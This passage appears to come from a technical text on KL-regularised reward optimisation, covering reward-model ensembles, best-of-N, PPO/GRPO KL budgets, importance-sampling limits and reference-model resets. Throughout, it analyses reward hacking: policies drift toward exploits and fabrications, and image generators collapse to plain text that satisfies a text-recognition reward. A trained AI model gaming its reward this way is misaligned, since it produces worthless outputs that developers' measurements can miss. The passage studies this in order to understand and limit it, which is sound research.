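Experimental results are consistent with this picture. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles of reward models reduced over-optimisation compared with a single reward model. Ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning seed, as we would expect if separate pretraining makes errors less correlated. But some kinds of reward hacking remained even with separate pretraining, because all the models in the ensemble made similar errors.

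### The ensembling theorem

Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that, at a fixed tilt strength, the expected gap in true value between the policy tilted by the average of $k$ proxies and the policy tilted by $V$ shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt k$. They assume that the proxies are bounded and independent draws from one distribution, such as repeated training runs, and that for every response the average score over this distribution equals $V$.

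The first step in the proof is to compute the average proxy's mean squared error on base-model outputs. Expanding the square gives products of different proxies' errors, which have expected value zero because the errors are independent and have mean zero. The mean squared error therefore falls like $1/k$. The earlier bound, with constant $C_\beta$, then converts this error into a loss of true value.

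That constant makes the guarantee weak at ordinary ensemble sizes. For rewards between $-1$ and 1 and $\beta=5$, the proof works with $C_\beta=5e^{10}\approx110{,}000$. If the true value has standard deviation 0.5 and each proxy has a root-mean-square error of 0.2, guaranteeing a loss below 0.1 would take about 12 billion reward models. The real loss may be far smaller than the bound.

In the Gaussian example, tilting with a fixed strength $\beta$ raises the mean true value by $\beta\sigma_V^2$ for any number of proxies $k$, so the loss is zero even with one proxy. Adding proxies reduces the KL divergence needed for this gain, from $\frac{\beta^2}{2}(\sigma_V^2+\sigma_X^2)$ with one proxy towards $\frac{\beta^2}{2}\sigma_V^2$ as $k$ grows. At a fixed tilt strength, ensembling can raise the true value only if the error depends on the true value.

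The assumption that scores are correct on average rules out the shared errors that cause the ceiling. Independent training runs do not guarantee that the assumption holds, because every run may learn the same mistake from the same preference data. If the average score over all possible runs is $V+b$ instead of $V$, a large ensemble approaches the policy tilted by $V+b$. For example, if every reward model on the four-response prompt gives the fabrication D a score of 3 and scores the other responses correctly, averaging a thousand of them still leaves D with 29% of the outputs at $\beta=1$. Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave systematic bias to future work.

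## Do the limit theorems apply to single outputs at realistic KL budgets?

The tilt formula and the identities that follow from it hold exactly for a single output at any KL budget. The limit theorems describe large batches or very long outputs. At the budgets developers use, these theorems help explain why the tilt is exponential but add little to what the exact results predict.

### Exact results and limiting results

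| Result | Holds for one output? | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| The tilted policy has the highest mean reward for its KL divergence | Yes | Finite $Z_\beta$ |
| The h-transform generates the tilted policy token by token | Yes | Finite $Z_\beta$ |
| Covariance formulas give the change in mean true value | Yes | Finite tilted averages |
| Donsker–Varadhan bounds limit the mean value or error | Yes | Light tail of the bounded quantity |
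| Gibbs conditioning leads to the tilt | Only as $n\to\infty$ | Independent outputs, fixed threshold |
| A high reward has a single most likely split | Only as $n\to\infty$ | Unique minimum of the joint rate function |
| Best-of-N approaches the tilt | Only as $m\to\infty$ | $N=e^{m\delta}$, additive reward, short memory |

The first three results describe the ideal tilted policy, which training may not reach. The Donsker–Varadhan bounds apply to every policy. Yang and colleagues also show that any policy with nearly optimal reward for its KL budget must be close to the tilted policy.

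*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* shows that with a pass-or-fail reward, the tilted policy approaches the base model conditioned on passing as the tilt gets stronger. If the base model passes with probability $p$, the tilted policy's KL divergence from the base model never exceeds $-\log p$, which is 1.2 nats when $p$ is 30% and 6.9 nats when $p$ is 0.1%.

For a single output, the split between true value and error is exact only on average. In the earlier Gaussian example, outputs with a reward of exactly 5 have a mean true value of 4 with a standard deviation of 0.45. For batches of 100 outputs with an average reward of 5, the standard deviation of the average true value is only 0.045. The average can also be unlike any typical output, as in the rare-exploit example at $\beta=4$, where half the outputs are good and half are worthless.

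### How large are real budgets?

The best-of-N bound, $\log N-(N-1)/N$, is 1.8 nats for $N=16$, 5.9 nats for $N=1{,}000$ and about 10 nats for the 60,000 candidates in Gao and colleagues' largest experiment. Each further tenfold increase in $N$ adds only about 2.3 nats.

At 0.1 nats per token, the equivalence theorem for best-of-N would require about $e^{50}$, or $5\times10^{21}$, candidates for a 500-token output. Using the whole 50-nat KL budget would take $e$ times as many.

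The table shows how best-of-N compares with the tilt if rewards are Gaussian. Gains are in standard deviations of the base model's reward.

| $N$ | KL (nats) | KL per token, 500 tokens | Gain from best-of-N | Gain from the tilt at the same KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.004 | 1.77 | 1.92 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 0.007 | 2.51 | 2.69 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.012 | 3.24 | 3.44 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 0.016 | 3.85 | 4.05 |
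| $e^{51}$ | 50 | 0.1 | 9.84 | 10.00 |

Best-of-16 already achieves 92% of the possible gain, so best-of-$N$ can perform well at small $N$ without a limit of long outputs. Its performance does depend on the reward distribution. With exponential rewards, best-of-100 achieves only 76% of the tilt's gain at the same divergence.

Divergences measured in reinforcement learning are in a similar range. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared PPO and GRPO checkpoints at whole-output divergences of up to 9.1 nats on one task and 8.0 on another. Training code often estimates the divergence one token at a time, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. An average of 0.02 nats per token is equivalent to 10 nats for a 500-token output.

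The penalty coefficient alone does not determine the KL budget. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) used an exact-match reward and a coefficient of 0.001 in runs on school mathematics problems. If the reference is the base model, the tilt strength is 1,000, and the ideal policy multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{1000}$. Even a coefficient of 0.04 would multiply them by $e^{25}$, or about 70 billion. Such small penalties hardly restrict the ideal policy, which would pass almost every time with a KL divergence of about $-\log p$ nats, where $p$ is the reference model's pass rate. GRPO strengthens the tilt further because it divides rewards by their standard deviation within a group of samples, which is at most about one half for a pass-or-fail reward.

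Some developers use no penalty. Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, cite large-scale training recipes both with and without one. In their experiments without a penalty, a three-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to give correct answers scored 66.9% on a mathematics benchmark at the end of training, about the same as at an earlier checkpoint. When they instead rewarded text with high probability under the base model, the score fell from 63.5% at an early checkpoint to 19.6% at the end. Mittal and colleagues attribute the collapse to a bias towards short outputs, which tend to have higher total log-probability.

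Even without a KL penalty, a policy can maximize an exact-match reward and still give varied correct answers, at a KL divergence of $-\log p$ from the base model. The policy that maximizes the log-probability reward always produces the base model's most probable text, even if that text is useless.

### What does $n$ count?

When the Gibbs principle is applied to a batch, $n$ is the number of complete outputs, each of which can be short. But with a tilt of 5.9 nats per output, a batch of ten reaches the required average reward with probability at most $e^{-59}$, or about one in $4\times10^{25}$, so no one could carry out this selection. The Gibbs principle describes one member of such a batch in the limit of large $n$, whereas the tilt formula directly gives the optimal policy for one output.

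In the token reading, $n$ is the output's length $m$, and the reward must be a sum of terms that each depend on a short run of tokens. The KL penalty is a sum over tokens, but according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, training typically applies the reward model's score only at the end of the response.

Even when the reward is a sum of per-token scores, applying large deviation theory to the tokens of a single output adds little at ordinary KL budgets. Cramér's theorem holds the average score per token fixed as the number of tokens $m$ grows, so the total divergence grows in proportion to $m$. If we fix the total divergence instead, the required change in the average score shrinks like $1/\sqrt m$, and the central limit theorem is enough to describe it.

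For example, suppose each of 500 independent tokens scores 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise. With a KL budget of 6 nats, the exact tilt raises the expected total from 150 to 186.2, while the Gaussian approximation gives 185.5. The difference is about 2% of the gain.

### How close do practical methods come to the frontier?

Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated the best possible reward at each KL divergence for two tasks. One was to give safe answers to BeaverTails, a set of prompts designed to elicit harmful responses, with a seven-billion-parameter model. The other was to summarise Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset with a one-billion-parameter model. For each prompt, they scored 10,000 base-model responses. They then estimated the tilted reward and KL divergence at tilt strengths from 0.1 to 100 by replacing the base-model averages in the formulas with sample averages.

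The table gives the largest gain in mean reward within the frontier's range of divergences. For PPO and GRPO, this gain is the best result from 13 settings on BeaverTails and 15 on TL;DR.

| Method | BeaverTails, up to 9.14 nats | TL;DR, up to 7.96 nats |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated frontier | 2.764 | 0.387 |
| Best-of-N | 2.722 (98%) | 0.385 (99%) |
| GRPO | 2.117 (77%) | 0.282 (73%) |
| PPO | 2.084 (75%) | 0.214 (55%) |

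Monteiro Paes and colleagues considered the two best PPO runs on TL;DR too noisy for their main comparison, and the next best run gained only 0.187. The maxima in the table may occur at different divergences, but PPO and GRPO are also well below the frontier in the paper's plots at every divergence tested.

The agreement between best-of-N and the frontier is partly a result of the method at the high-divergence end. Let $w_i$ be the share of the tilted weight on response $i$ in a sample of $n$ responses. The paper's KL estimate then works out as

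$$\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}=\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\log(nw_i)\le\log n.$$

With 10,000 responses per prompt, the estimated KL can be at most log 10,000, or 9.21 nats. The BeaverTails frontier ends at 9.14 nats, where nearly all the weight for a prompt falls on its highest-scoring response. The reward at the end of the estimated frontier is therefore close to the mean reward of best-of-10,000, which is the average maximum of 10,000 base-model rewards.

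If rewards were Gaussian, the true frontier at 8.2 nats would be 4.05 standard deviations above the base mean. The estimated frontier would average at most 3.85, because a weighted average of sampled rewards cannot exceed the highest one. Best-of-10,000 would look optimal even though it falls 5% short of the true frontier. Monteiro Paes and colleagues find that small samples underestimate the achievable reward and cut the frontier off too early. The comparison is more informative at moderate divergences, where many responses share the weight.

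This bias cannot explain the results for PPO and GRPO, since a higher true frontier would make their shortfall larger. The shortfall also measures how far a trained policy is from the tilt. The earlier bound on near-optimal policies is exact when both policies have the same KL divergence from the base model, so a policy whose mean reward is lower by $\eta$ is $\beta\eta$ nats from $\pi_\beta$. For Gaussian rewards, a policy with 77% of the possible gain at a divergence of $\varepsilon$ nats is therefore about $0.46\varepsilon$ nats from the tilt. Such a policy may have changed the odds between outputs with equal rewards, which tilting never does, so its true value can be higher or lower than the tilt's prediction.

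Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest that current reinforcement-learning methods have a structural limitation. The choice of penalty may also contribute. The GRPO runs on BeaverTails used penalty coefficients from 0.003 to 0.02, which correspond to tilt strengths from about 330 down to 50 before GRPO rescales the rewards. The estimated frontier stops at a tilt strength of 100. The plotted checkpoints were therefore probably still moving toward a more distant optimum, and tilting theory does not require training to follow the frontier before it gets there.

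### How many samples does a tilt need?

We can estimate a tilted average from base-model samples by importance sampling, which gives each sample $y$ the weight $\rho(y)=\pi_\beta(y)/\pi_0(y)$. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) prove in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that this requires roughly $e^L$ samples, where $L=\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\beta\|\pi_0)$.

A typical output of the tilted policy has a weight of around $e^L$. The outputs that have most of the tilted policy's probability therefore have a total base probability of around $e^{-L}$, and a sample of far fewer than $e^L$ outputs from the base model would contain hardly any of them.

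The theorem has two halves. Let $f$ be the quantity whose tilted average we want. With $n=e^{L+t}$ samples, the expected absolute error is at most

$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[f^2]}\left(e^{-t/4}+2\sqrt{P_{\pi_\beta}(\log\rho>L+t/2)}\right).$$

With only $n=e^{L-t}$ samples, even the average weight, which should be 1, is unlikely to come out close to 1. For any $\delta$ between 0 and 1, the probability that it reaches $1-\delta$ is at most

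$$e^{-t/2}+\frac{P_{\pi_\beta}(\log\rho\le L-t/2)}{1-\delta}.$$

Chatterjee and Diaconis prove a similar result for estimates that divide by the sum of the weights, as the frontier estimates do.

The threshold is sharp only if $\log\rho$ varies little compared with $L$. Under the tilted policy, the standard deviation of $\log\rho$ is $\beta$ times that of the reward. In the earlier example of a checker that passes 30% of responses, tilting batches of 100 until half the responses pass requires a KL divergence of 8.7 nats per batch, so $e^L$ is about 6,100 batches. But $\log\rho$ has a standard deviation of 4.2, and values within one standard deviation of $L$ correspond to between about 90 and 420,000 batches. A calculation based on the variance of the weights would suggest 37 million batches, but Chatterjee and Diaconis show that this method can greatly overstate the number needed.

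*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) notes that such bounds also limit how large a divergence a given number of samples can handle. For Gaussian rewards, 10,000 samples cover a tilt of about 5.8 nats if we leave a margin of one standard deviation of $\log\rho$. The paper suggests reducing the divergence by tempering, which here would mean using a weaker tilt.

An estimate from too small a sample can look stable even when it is badly wrong. In the rare-exploit example at $\beta=5$, the tilted policy has a divergence of 32.3 nats, and 99.3% of its outputs are exploits. Only 1.6% of its outputs score below 7.65. Yet an estimate of that share from 10,000 base-model samples is exactly 100% with probability at least 99.999%, by the second half of Chatterjee and Diaconis's theorem for normalised weights. The sample contains no exploits, so nothing in it shows that they are missing.

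Rare failures require even more samples. Estimating the probability of a rare event $A$ under the tilted policy to within a small relative error takes roughly $e^{L_A}$ samples, where $L_A$ is the KL divergence of the tilted policy, conditioned on $A$, from the base model. At $\beta=2$ in the same example, the whole policy is only 2 nats from the base model, but the policy conditioned on an exploit is 22 nats away. A few hundred samples would be enough to estimate the mean reward, but estimating the share of exploits would take about 3.6 billion. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) refines this theorem with a simpler condition that is necessary and sufficient.

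To predict the effects of strong tilts, we must therefore extrapolate beyond the sampled rewards. In the exploit example, extending the curve for ordinary outputs to $\beta=5$ would give a predicted mean true value of 5, but the actual value is 0.03.

### What happens when training resets the reference model?

Reinforcement learning can move the policy further than base-model samples allow because it samples from the current policy. Some methods also replace the reference model with a recent version of the policy as training proceeds. The KL penalty then limits how far the policy moves in each round, but not its total distance from the base model.

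Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, analyse this for image generators. Suppose that each round reaches the optimum of the KL-penalised objective with tilt strength $\beta$, and that the next round uses the resulting policy as its reference. Each round multiplies the probabilities by another factor of $e^{\beta U}$, so after $K$ rounds

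$$\pi_K(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{K\beta U(y)}.$$

The tilt strength grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so for Gaussian rewards the divergence from the base model grows with the square of that number. Ten rounds of 0.5 nats each produce a divergence of 50 nats from the base model, rather than the 5 nats you would get by adding them. Best-of-N would need about $10^{22}$ candidates to reach the same divergence.

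The table applies this calculation to the rare-exploit example, with $\beta=1$ in every round.

| Round | Share of exploits | KL from the previous policy | KL from the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 in 10 million | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.005% | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 0.7% | 0.5 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 50% | 2.3 | 17.3 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 1.2 | 32.3 |

A developer who measured only the divergence from the latest reference would see three nearly identical rounds before exploits took over.

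Zhu and colleagues add a second penalty that keeps the policy close to the original model. In the idealised calculation, let $c$ be the coefficient of the penalty towards the latest reference and $c_0$ that of the penalty towards the original. If the reference has tilt strength $\beta_k$ relative to the original model, the next optimum has

$$\beta_{k+1}=\frac{c\,\beta_k+1}{c+c_0}.$$

This converges to $1/c_0$, the tilt strength that the second penalty would give by itself. The first penalty affects only the speed of convergence. With $c=1$ and $c_0=0.1$, the coefficients that Zhu and colleagues used for rendering text in images, the limit is 10, and each round covers one eleventh of the remaining distance. This simplifies their method, which updates the reference gradually and varies the strength of the second penalty with the reward.

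In their experiments, the reward rose faster when the reference followed the policy quickly. But the divergence from the original model became large and unstable, and the images collapsed to plain text on flat backgrounds, which satisfied the text-recognition reward. This supports the concern about drift, but the experiments did not test whether the tilt strength grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Tilt accumulates more slowly with gradual updates than with complete resets.

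The same issue can arise with language models. *Target Policy Optimization* notes that iterative versions of GRPO can use the current policy as the reference. Its own small-scale GRPO experiments penalised divergence from the policy that had generated the latest samples, with a coefficient of 0.04. Removing this penalty made training collapse when the reward was sparse and came only at the end. The penalty therefore stabilised training, but it did not limit how far the policy could eventually move from its starting point.
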